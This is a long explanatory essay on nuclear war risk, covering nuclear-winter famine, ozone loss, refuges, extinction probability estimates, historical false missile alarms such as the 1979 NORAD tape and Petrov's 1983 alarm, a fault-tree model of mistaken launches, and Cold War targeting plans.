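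Sharing food equally would not help in the worst case, argues Vasco Grilo, a researcher who has worked as a contractor for a charity that studies food in disasters, in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*. With 150 Tg of soot, dividing the world's food equally would give each person about 1,080 kilocalories a day, even if none were wasted and no grain were fed to animals. The body uses about 1,145 at rest, so everyone would slowly starve. The same food could keep about 57% of people alive if they received 1,911 kilocalories each and the others received none. Unequal access to food would therefore kill many people in a nuclear winter but make extinction less likely.

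The study leaves out several things that would make the famine worse, including shortages of fuel and fertiliser, killing frosts and the loss of pollinators. It also leaves out hardier crops, greenhouses and new farmland in warmer places, which would make the famine milder. The study is good evidence that 150 Tg of soot would kill most people unless they adapted very fast, but it provides very little evidence about whether the last few million would live.

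### Ozone loss and ultraviolet light

Soot heats the stratosphere and speeds up the destruction of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Xia's crop model did not include this effect. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used existing simulations of wars with 5 and 150 Tg of soot to estimate how the ozone loss would affect people.

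With 5 Tg of soot, ultraviolet-B, the ultraviolet light that causes most sunburn, peaked within about two years at 20% above normal in one simulation and 55% above normal in another, which included more of the chemicals that city fires release. With 150 Tg, the soot blocked about 90% of ultraviolet-B within six months. The soot then thinned while the ozone was still badly damaged, and by the eighth or ninth year ultraviolet-B was about 40% above normal. In the tropics, the ultraviolet index passed 35; anything above 11 counts as extreme.

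In the worst years, people with fair or light brown skin would start to burn in less than 15 minutes in most regions. The smaller war would cause an estimated 5,300 to 9,800 extra deaths from skin cancer in the first 10 to 15 years, and between 21,000 and 75,000 over a century. Skin cancer killed roughly 72,000 people in 2000 alone. The larger war would cause about 8,500 fewer such deaths in 15 years, because the years of darkness would reduce exposure to ultraviolet light more than the later glare would increase it. That last figure is useful only as a measure of exposure, because Xu's team held the population at its 2000 level and assumed that everyone lived normally.

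Skin cancer therefore adds almost nothing to the risk of extinction, and hats and long sleeves would prevent much of it. Damage to crops and sea life could matter far more, but nobody has yet worked out how large it would be. After a large war, ultraviolet light would be strongest just as farmland was warming up again and survivors needed to spend long days outdoors planting it.

A small nuclear war might do heavy damage to the ozone layer. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports on simulations that Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal presented in Vienna in May 2026. Her team found that because smoke from the tropics rose higher and stayed up longer, 5 Tg of soot from South Asia destroyed more ozone than 16 Tg from a war between the United States and Russia, and increased ultraviolet light by up to 30% even in tropical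 areas.

### Refuges and food without sunlight

Australia is the clearest exception to the famine. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* cites figures from Xia's study showing that Australia's output of major crops and sea fish would be 24% higher than normal in the second year of the 150 Tg case. Australia is warm, it grows far more wheat than its people eat, and the cooler weather would suit spring wheat. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Together they have more than 30 million people, thousands of times as many as most estimates of the number needed for the species to recover.

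The Australian result is less certain than it looks because Xia's team assumed that winter wheat would respond like spring wheat, although winter wheat grows in colder months and could suffer more. The team also expected Australia to receive refugees from hungrier countries.

*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand might feed itself alone, in cases from no nuclear winter to a severe one. It assumes that all trade ends, even with Australia, and it leaves out food waiting for export, mostly milk powder and frozen meat, because those stocks would soon run out.

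Other foods that need little or no sunlight include mushrooms, sugar made from plant fibre, and single-cell protein, which comes from microbes that grow on methane or hydrogen. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) finds that it seems feasible for the United States to live on industrial food if farming stopped completely, given some warning. Single-cell protein does not provide complete nutrition, so the country would also have to produce other foods or supplements on a huge scale, which the paper describes as possible but challenging. The paper focuses on the United States as one of the countries best placed to succeed.

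But the United States would also be one of the first targets in a large nuclear war. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which plans balanced diets for a world with 150 Tg of soot, lists the state of industry, energy and trade among its main uncertainties. Industrial food would help much more in a volcanic winter, which leaves factories standing, than after a war that destroys them. After a nuclear war, it would help most in countries that were not attacked.

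Refuges also make intent more important. Governments at war would have little military reason to bomb New Zealand or the highlands of Papua New Guinea, whether the war began by design or through a false alarm, but someone who wanted to kill everyone would have a strong reason to. One team in a forecasting tournament on extinction risks thought that even all-out wars between the big powers would probably leave survivors, and that extinction would require some of those powers to try to "take literally everyone down with them".

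### How few people could rebuild the species

Biologists have tried to estimate the smallest population that can last. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed a rule of thumb that a population needs 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long term. The total population has to be several times larger, because some people are too young or too old to have children and others never do. In 2007 Lochran Traill and colleagues pooled estimates for 212 species and found a median minimum of about 4,200 individuals.

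Vermeer's figure of a few thousand people is therefore a reasonable guess, though it is based on animals and plants, which do not build houses or store grain as people do. The *Lancet* commission used a similar threshold of 5,000 survivors, but that is a definition chosen for counting and does not show that a slightly smaller group would die out.

The survivors' location would matter as much as their number. One forecaster in the tournament pointed out that Antarctica alone has about 5,000 people in summer. They would be among the worst placed people on Earth, because ships and aircraft bring in nearly all their food. Five thousand farmers and fishers on a temperate island, with seeds, tools and livestock, would be much more likely to survive.

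### How failures could spread

People could go hungry even in a country that grows enough food. Australia and New Zealand import most of their fuel. Without it, farmers could not run tractors, and lorries could not bring the harvest to cities.

Nick Ritchie of the University of York examines this kind of chain in *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, an October 2026 white paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. He argues that food, water, energy, trade and finance systems are closely linked and built for efficiency, with little spare capacity. Even a limited nuclear exchange could raise food prices sharply and bring down water and power supplies far from the fighting, just when people most needed their governments to function. In *Global Nuclear Effects*, Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025) make a similar case about markets, supply chains and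 digital networks, and think decades of globalisation have made older estimates of the economic damage outdated.

Grilo doubts that such a war would bring down civilisation everywhere. He cites an estimate that the largest first strike by any country could destroy 65,300 square kilometres, or 3.4% of the world's urban area. Area is a poor measure of the risk of collapse, since losing a few ports, refineries and financial centres could do far more harm than their size suggests. Reviewers of his essay also raised the possibility that power grids would fail because of electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy from nuclear explosions that can damage electrical equipment over a wide area.

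Hunger would also lead to deaths from other causes. Starving people have weaker immune systems, and refugees in crowded camps would have little clean water or medicine. Countries with food might have to fight to keep it. How people would respond is hard to model. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, asks whether they would hoard food or share it, and concludes that any answer is basically speculation. A general reason, according to the National Academies, is that systems that depend on one another can behave in complex ways that nobody can predict.

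Losing ports, power grids and banks would make collapse more likely, and could cut the number of survivors from a billion to a hundred million. It is a much weaker argument for extinction, because the people who depend most on these systems live in cities and rich countries. A banking crisis would barely affect a village in Papua New Guinea that grows its own food, though the village might still starve if cold and darkness ruined its crops.

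### Putting a number on it

Several people have tried to estimate the probability that nuclear war will cause extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, at about one in 1,000 over the next century. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) debated such risks and then estimated them. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Grilo reports the median answers in his essay and adds his own estimate, which is far lower.

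| Source | What it covers | Total risk | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe, 2021–2120 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Tournament: 88 superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 1 in 105,000 |
| Tournament: 13 nuclear experts | Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 1 in 14,000 |
| Tournament: 14 general experts on existential risk | Extinction by 2100 | 0.7% | 1 in 11,000 |
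| Tournament: 58 experts in other fields | Extinction by 2100 | 0.19% | 1 in 41,000 |
| Grilo | Extinction, in a typical year from 2025 to 2050 | – | 1 in 170 billion |

Grilo's figure is about 6 in a trillion per year. He started by multiplying three probabilities:

- the yearly chance that someone explodes a nuclear weapon in war, 1.31%, from a public forecasting site
- the chance that the war then leaves the world with too little food, 4.22%, from a simulation of how many weapons would hit cities and how much soot they would make, with a threshold of 84 Tg
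- the chance that a food shortage of that size causes extinction, one in a million

This gives

0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 ≈ 5.5 × 10^−10.

He then used the death tolls of past wars to estimate the yearly risk that any war would end the species, and got 6.4 × 10^−14. The geometric mean of his two estimates (the square root of their product) is 5.9 × 10^−12.

The third probability is the weakest part of Grilo's estimate. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so Grilo took one in a million as the chance of extinction. But that is an average over all years, most of them uneventful, and the chance of dying out must be much higher in a year of worldwide famine.

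Luke Oman, whose 2007 climate simulations with Robock showed a severe nuclear winter, once guessed that 150 Tg of soot would carry a risk of extinction between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. Even this low guess would make Grilo's first result 10 to 100 times higher. If the chance were 1%, the ceiling Ladish gave for a war with full arsenals, the result would be about one in 180,000 per year, close to the superforecasters' answer. Different assumptions about this chance, which nobody has measured, can therefore explain most of the gap between Grilo's result and the tournament's.

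The second estimate relies on the death tolls of past wars. These are poor evidence about a war that might starve neutral countries on every continent, because no past war could have done that. Taking the geometric mean of the two estimates also gave the second one great influence. An ordinary average would have been 47 times higher.

A result this small also has to allow for the chance that the whole model is wrong. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that Grilo has badly misunderstood the problem, and that the yearly risk would then be one in a million. That possibility alone contributes

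0.001 × 0.000001 = 10^−9,

about 170 times his figure. Grilo acknowledges that people should be sceptical when a model gives such a low risk. He replies that unknown factors could make the true risk lower as well as higher. They could, but the two errors are not equally important. If the risk is really zero, he has overstated it by 6 in a trillion, whereas an error in the other direction could be millions of times larger.

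His criticism of the higher estimates is better. People find it hard to think about very small probabilities, and there is little evidence that anyone can forecast events as rare as extinction. Many tournament participants wrote that they could hardly imagine fewer than 5,000 survivors, yet the medians still imply a real chance of that outcome. The nuclear experts' figure of 0.55% is the median of only 13 people's estimates. The estimates support the view that direct extinction is very unlikely, but they are too uncertain to show whether the yearly risk is nearer one in 100,000 or one in a billion.

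### Whether survivors would die out later

The indirect view needs evidence that a population that survived the war would be likely to die out afterwards. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats, such as an asteroid that a ruined world could not deflect. The example illustrates the idea well, but the chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth in the coming century is only about one in 120,000.

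Fossils offer some support, since several mass extinctions seem to have had more than one cause. The asteroid, for example, struck a world that huge volcanic eruptions had already damaged. But some of those combinations took thousands of years to cause extinctions, and survivors of a war might recover in that time.

The long survival of early humans and their relatives counts against the indirect view. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used that record to estimate that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000. Over a recovery of 1,000 years, the chance is at most about 0.11%. Survivors of a war could well face a higher yearly risk than early humans did, but it would have to be about 100 times higher for their chance of dying out over those 1,000 years to exceed 10%.

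Populations have recovered from enormous losses. Epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed around 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, by one estimate, and the survivors' descendants number in the tens of millions today. Small, isolated communities are more fragile. The Norse settlements in Greenland, which had perhaps 2,000 people, disappeared in the fifteenth century after the climate cooled and trade with Europe declined. Some of the settlers may have left, however, and the Inuit in Greenland survived the same cold.

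For the species to die out, every such community would have to fail. Suppose that a war left 100 isolated groups and that each had a 90% chance of dying out for reasons of its own. The chance that all of them would fail is

0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003,

or about one in 38,000. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has made a similar argument, that survivors scattered across the world would face different dangers and could not easily all die from the same one. The calculation fails if something threatens every group at once, such as a second nuclear winter or an engineered disease.

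An engineered disease that spreads from person to person would need travellers to carry it to the last isolated groups. Travel and working laboratories are more likely after a war that leaves much of the world's industry intact. Ruhl asks whether using nuclear weapons would weaken the taboo against biological ones. If it did, a war too small to cause a nuclear winter might still raise the risk of extinction by making the surviving governments more willing to build and use biological weapons.

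## How a nuclear war could start by mistake, and how likely that is

The risk from famine, fallout or a later collapse depends on how often nuclear wars start. No leader has ordered a nuclear launch because of a false alarm, so the evidence about mistaken launches comes from alarms that people caught in time. The American records are the fullest because the government has declassified many of them.

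Around 1980 the American warning system had three levels of emergency conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts checked what a sensor had picked up. A threat assessment conference added senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference added the president. After a run of false alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that possible threats to North America had led to 147 display conferences and four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, but nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

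A falling rocket body caused one of the four threat assessment conferences, and a real Soviet missile exercise caused another. The other two came from faults inside NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that runs the warning system.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack on the United States because test software had fed a simulated attack into the live display. Newspapers blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, and NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

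The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Officers called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. In *NORAD False Alarm*, a set of memoranda by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that officers noticed within about a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. The conference ruled out an attack in less than six minutes, and no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

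Other accounts are more alarming. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. A later release by the National Security Archive reports that, eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, NORAD concluded an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown wrote within two weeks and could question everyone involved, but he also had reason to reassure the president. In all the accounts, the alarm never reached Carter.

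### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two missiles coming from submarines, then 200 seconds later it showed 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. SAC still told its bomber crews to start their engines, a precaution it took even when it doubted a warning, because bombers on the ground are easy to destroy. Over the next few minutes, SAC's display showed 2,020 more missiles. The Pentagon's display showed 200 and then 220, all of which had supposedly landed already. Officers called a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), the Department of Defense report that Brown sent to Carter.

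The cause was a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that its lines were open, in the same format as a real attack report but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip failed and turned some of the zeros into twos. Officers recognised the error because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and each command post saw a different attack. NORAD then installed software to catch the fault, but the software missed it when it happened again on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again.

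Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. Auditors from the GAO, which investigates federal spending for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements are compatible, since starting the engines was arguably premature but the crews could not attack without an order from the president. Brown told Carter the situation was "very serious". He also worried that people might ignore a real alarm after repeated false ones.

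The most famous story from this period may also date from June 1980. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November 1979, but the November alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time, and both the hour and the numbers fit 3 June 1980 better. If the story is accurate, the alarm came closer to reaching the president than the conference records suggest.

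### Petrov's alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a warning centre south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. Relations between the superpowers were very bad, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board earlier that month.

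The likely cause was sunlight. According to a technical analysis on armscontrol.ru, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up near the autumn equinox, so high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor.

Chatham House, a London research institute, says that if Petrov had reported a real attack, the Soviet leadership might have issued a preliminary command, which would have made the command system ready to carry a launch order. This is a more limited claim than the popular one that Petrov saved the world. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, thinks that even a preliminary command would still have been far from war. Petrov could neither approve nor stop a launch, false alarms were common, and the Soviet Union had procedures for checking them. Podvig thinks the leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before deciding to fire.

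Podvig's objection is a strong argument against the idea that one man alone prevented nuclear war, but it is weaker evidence that the danger was small, because nobody knows whether frightened leaders would have followed the procedure.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. A single such missile could start a larger attack if its warhead exploded high in the air and blinded the radars. The radar worked correctly, but the operators had not received the notice of the launch that Norway sent Russia weeks earlier.

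The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers followed the rocket until they could tell it was heading away from Russia. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler wrote that they knew of no other false alarm in which an American or Russian leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response.

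Sceptics doubt that Yeltsin came near to ordering a nuclear strike. The alarm was about a single rocket, relations with the West were fairly good, and Russia could still have retaliated with its submarines if he had waited. Some suspected him of exaggerating the episode to look in command while his war in Chechnya was going badly. The open briefcase is good evidence that the alarm reached him, but it reveals little about what he was inclined to do.

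### The Indian missile of March 2022

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a conventional BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It landed about 124 kilometres inside the country and killed nobody. India admitted the launch two days later and at first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures.

India launched this missile by accident, and Pakistan chose not to retaliate. The incident is weak evidence that India could fire a nuclear weapon in the same way, because states put extra locks on nuclear weapons and India keeps most of its warheads in storage. It is better evidence about mistaken launches, because Pakistani officers were watching a real missile from a nuclear-armed rival and had no warning from India. Pakistan might have reacted very differently if the missile had arrived during the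 fighting of May 2025.

The American military has also lost track of nuclear weapons or lost contact with them. In 2007 an aircrew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the United States. In October 2010 controllers lost communication with 50 nuclear missiles for 45 minutes, but neither incident led to a launch.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He meant systems that are both complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one step follows another too fast for anyone to intervene. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, applied the theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He added that organisations learn badly from their mistakes,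 because they have other goals besides safety and officials want to avoid blame. Backup systems can also create new hazards.

High reliability theory began with a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where accidents are much rarer than the danger of the work would suggest. They found that the leaders of these organisations put safety first, pay for backups, train their staff constantly and let people on the spot act when they see something wrong.

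The events of 1979 and 1980 support both theories. As high reliability theory would predict, staff checked the alarming displays against separate sensor data instead of trusting the computer. Brown concluded that in November 1979 "the systems worked as designed". After the alarms, NORAD built a separate test centre, changed the format of its routine message and kept voice lines open between the command posts.

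NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing before November 1979, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. Reports had already criticized the upgrade of its computers, which had suffered delays, rising costs and poor performance, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*. A similar mistake had happened on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida because a test tape was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. In June 1980, the false warning reached the command posts through a message meant to make the system safer, which is the kind of hazard Sagan describes.

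Some officials shared his doubts about learning. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, argued in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the military should not review the problem alone, and proposed an outside commission.

High reliability theory better explains why people caught these alarms, while normal accident theory better explains why the alarms kept happening. La Porte objected that his group had never promised perfect safety, so the theories are not complete opposites. They disagree mainly about what would happen if several things went wrong at once. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles in an exercise, and the projected path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). If the chip had failed that night, officers could not have dismissed the false display by noting that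 the satellites had detected no launches.

### A fault tree for false alarms

Barrett and colleagues tried to turn this history into a probability. They used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out which combinations of failures would cause a disaster. Their disaster is a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia, which they call inadvertent nuclear war. The central calculation is

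launches per year = alarms per year × chance that an alarm reaches the leaders × chance that the leaders launch.

The following is a simplified version for periods of calm, using averages of their inputs.

- **Alarms per year.** From 1977 to 1983 the United States had either no threat assessment conferences or two in any year, an average of 0.86. If Russia has the same number, the total is 1.71.
- **Chance that an alarm reaches the leaders.** At that rate there would have been about 63 such alarms from 1975 to 2012. If something has never happened in *n* tries, the team's statistical rule gives it an average probability of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). Here that is 1 ÷ 65, or about 0.0154.
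- **Chance that the leaders launch.** Barrett and colleagues count one relevant case, the rocket of 1995, and Yeltsin did not launch. The same rule gives 1 ÷ 3.

The result is

1.71 × 0.0154 × 0.333 ≈ 0.0088,

or about 0.9% per year. The full model also includes crises and terrorist attacks that resemble a missile strike, and runs 10,000 times with different inputs. These are its results for the yearly probability of a mistaken launch.

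| Assumption | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would believe one only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The upper end of the first range is 350 times the lower end, and the team advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to single numbers.

### Calm and crisis

Barrett and colleagues assume that a crisis as dangerous as the Cuban Missile Crisis begins in about 2.7% of years and lasts 13 to 30 days. That averages little more than half a day of crisis per year, yet crises account for about half of the total risk.

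| | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per year | about 364.7 days | about 0.6 days |
| Evidence needed for a serious alarm | Two kinds of sensor | One kind of sensor, or a warning that nobody has explained in time |
| Chance that leaders launch if a false alarm reaches them | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Average contribution to the yearly risk | about 1% | about 1% |

A day of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as a calm day in this model. The main reason is that minor warnings, which are very common, add to the risk only during a crisis. The United States had between 43 and 255 missile display conferences per year from 1977 to 1983, and the team assumes that staff take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve each. A missile from a nearby submarine might leave Russian leaders almost no time to respond, so many warnings would still be unresolved when they had to decide. If both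 countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% per year.

The crisis figures are also a reason to doubt the model. If crises add 1% to the yearly risk and begin in only 2.7% of years, a typical crisis has roughly a one in three chance of ending in a mistaken launch. It would be unsurprising for the world to get through the Cuban Missile Crisis at those odds, but few people would accept so high a figure without strong evidence. Barrett and colleagues had no cases of a leader facing such an alarm in a crisis, so they treated every probability of a launch from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%.

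The calm estimate has the same weakness. It falls from 0.9% per year to about 0.03% if leaders would launch on only one in 100 of the false alarms that reached them. If the sceptics are right about 1995, the team's rule also makes a launch look more likely, even though the history becomes less frightening. Removing that case leaves no examples of a leader holding back, so the estimated chance of a launch rises from one in three to one in two. The team is also inconsistent about 1995. It counts that alarm as having reached a leader, but its calculation treats none of the 63 alarms as having done so. Including it would double the estimated chance of an alarm getting through.

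The data on alarms are also old, because NORAD stopped releasing its counts in the mid-1980s. The team assumed that Russia's system resembles the American one. The model leaves out accidental and unauthorised launches, inadvertent escalation and every other nuclear-armed state, so even an accurate estimate from it would not give the total risk of an unintended nuclear war.

### What a near miss is evidence of

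An alarm that ends harmlessly can be evidence that the safeguards work or that disaster was close. Of the 147 possible threats that American officers discussed in 1979 and early 1980, four reached the second level and none reached the president. Brown could fairly conclude that the system was filtering out errors. Sagan could reply that new kinds of errors kept occurring, and that all of them happened when nobody was expecting war.

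Four alarms are also too few to show much. Even if each had a 50% chance of reaching the president, there would be about a 6% chance that none did.

The number of independent checks left when an alarm ended is the most useful measure of how dangerous it was. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 look fairly safe by this measure, since officers had working sensors to consult and the president had not yet joined the call. Podvig and Chatham House disagree about the Petrov alarm largely because they differ on how many checks remained between his report and a launch. The Norwegian rocket alarm looks worst because it had reached the person who could order a launch, although he still had radar data.

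Several other kinds of data would help. Counts of alarms since the 1980s would show whether the fixes made them rarer. Records of how long staff took to explain each alarm would show how often they would have run out of time in a crisis. Unannounced exercises could test whether officers and leaders stay sceptical of alarms when they expect an attack. Russian, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani records would matter most, because almost everything in the model comes from one country. Governments have good reasons to keep much of this secret, but they could let a small group of outside researchers see it.

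The absence of a nuclear war so far is evidence only against a high yearly risk of one starting by mistake. Barrett and colleagues calculated in 2013 that 37 years without a mistaken launch was evidence against a yearly risk above 8%. After 51 years, the same test gives a limit of about 6%, which is still near the top of their estimated range for that risk.

### Forecasts of nuclear war from any cause

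Another approach is to ask experts. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 110 experts on nuclear risk gave a median probability of 5% that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median among superforecasters was 1%. The engineer Martin Hellman earlier estimated that deterrence between the United States and Russia would fail, for any reason, at a rate of about 1% per year.

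| Estimate | Event | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, median | Mistaken launch by the United States or Russia | 0.9% |
| Hellman | Nuclear war between the United States and Russia, from any cause | about 1% |
| Forecasting site that Grilo used | Any nuclear explosion in war | 1.3% |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill at least ten million people | 0.24% |
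| Superforecasters, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill at least ten million people | 0.05% |

Nuclear war by mistake cannot be more likely than nuclear war from all causes. If most mistaken launches would kill at least ten million people, the fault tree's median is therefore too high for the experts' forecast to be right. The fault tree and the forecast are consistent if many such wars would end before killing that many people, or if the true risk is in the lower part of the fault tree's range. If every war in the experts' forecast began with a false alarm in a time of calm, then at the alarm rates above, leaders would launch on about one in 11 of the false alarms that reached them, instead of one in three. The forecast also includes deliberate wars and wars that grow out of a crisis, so it implies that leaders are even less likely to launch on a false alarm.

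Forecasts of such rare events are unreliable, but they have one advantage over the fault tree: forecasters can consider the caution that leaders have shown in past crises without having to treat their own ignorance as a 50% chance of a launch. If even these lower rates stayed constant for 50 years, the chance of a war that killed at least ten million people would add up to about 11% at the experts' rate and 2.4% at the superforecasters'.

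## Whether a war begun by mistake would be smaller than one begun on purpose

An accidental launch could cause a nuclear winter only if it led to a very large war. Some argue that it would, because leaders reacting to a false alarm choose from attack plans that officers prepared long before. Those plans already set the size of the attack, so the alarm affects only its timing. Others argue that mistakes tend to be small, because a single stray missile or an unexpected warning in peacetime gives both sides time to ask what happened and good reason to stop.

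### The argument from prepared options

The US government has never declassified a complete nuclear war plan, but papers about the plans of the 1960s and 1970s show how large the options were. The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, assigned targets to the country's long-range bombers, missiles and submarines. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) lists the plan's five options in 1971.

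| Option | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | Nuclear forces | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Pre-emptive | All military forces | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Pre-emptive | All military forces, cities and industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | All military forces | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory | All military forces, cities and industry | 4,000 | 6,400 |

In 1971, a president who believed a false radar report of Soviet missiles in flight could have ordered either of the two retaliatory options, one with about 3,200 weapons and the other with about 4,000, less any strikes he decided to withhold.

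Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger were startled when officers briefed them on the nuclear war plan in January 1969. Kissinger pressed for options for smaller attacks, and in 1974 Nixon ordered the Pentagon to prepare a wide range of them. But a Pentagon study had already found that American forces could carry out a preplanned attack well but were poorly equipped to run a limited war, because the command centres might not survive long enough. A later official memo, published by the National Security Archive, describes a doctrine for limited nuclear war that lacked some of the defences needed to make it practical.

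Today's president probably has much smaller strike options, and may soon have more of them. In August 2026 the Pentagon was planning new guidance that would emphasise shorter-range weapons and limited strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). In testimony published in Klippenstein's *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026), Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, confirmed that the department was increasing the president's nuclear options.

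Limited strike options weaken the argument from prepared plans, but less than they seem to. Officials designed them for regional wars, in which a few explosions might persuade an enemy to stop. If someone believes that hundreds of warheads are about to destroy the American silos, firing five missiles would leave nearly all the others exposed to the attack. The reason for launching on warning is therefore also a reason to launch most of the land-based force.

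### Targets in cities and the power to hold back

Early American plans treated cities as targets in their own right. A 1956 Strategic Air Command study listed targets in 1,200 cities, according to IBTimes UK's *Cold War-era document reveals US plans to nuke 1,200 cities*. Under the first SIOP, a Russian city the size of Nagasaki would have received three 80-kiloton weapons, the National Security Archive reports. Their combined yield was 12 times that of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Unredacted (2011), the archive's blog, put the expected deaths from that plan at 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles.

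A military review published by the National Security Archive (2018) shows that by 1964 the president could spare some lives by withholding strikes on China or on particular countries in Eastern Europe. Attacks on cities and industry were a separate option, and some officers hoped that the Soviet Union would spare American cities in return. The highest-priority target list also left out nuclear command posts in major cities. By 1971 the president could choose to spare the main command centres in Moscow and Beijing, so that someone would be left to negotiate with.

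Avoiding cities would have cut the estimated deaths by only about a fifth. American officials estimated that a surprise attack on Soviet forces and cities would kill 70 million people, and that surface bursts on military targets alone would kill 55 million. The planners also measured damage from blast but not from fire, so they could choose an option because it spared cities from direct attack without knowing how much of those cities would burn.

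The power to withhold is most useful before a launch. Commanders can recall bombers but not ballistic missiles, and the missiles on alert carry no device for destroying them in flight. Control could also fail if the leaders died. In 1964, Lyndon Johnson approved instructions that allowed senior commanders to respond to a confirmed nuclear attack if they could not reach the president or his successors. The instructions required an all-out strike on the whole communist bloc except Yugoslavia, even if some of those countries had taken no part in the attack. Johnson removed that requirement in 1968.

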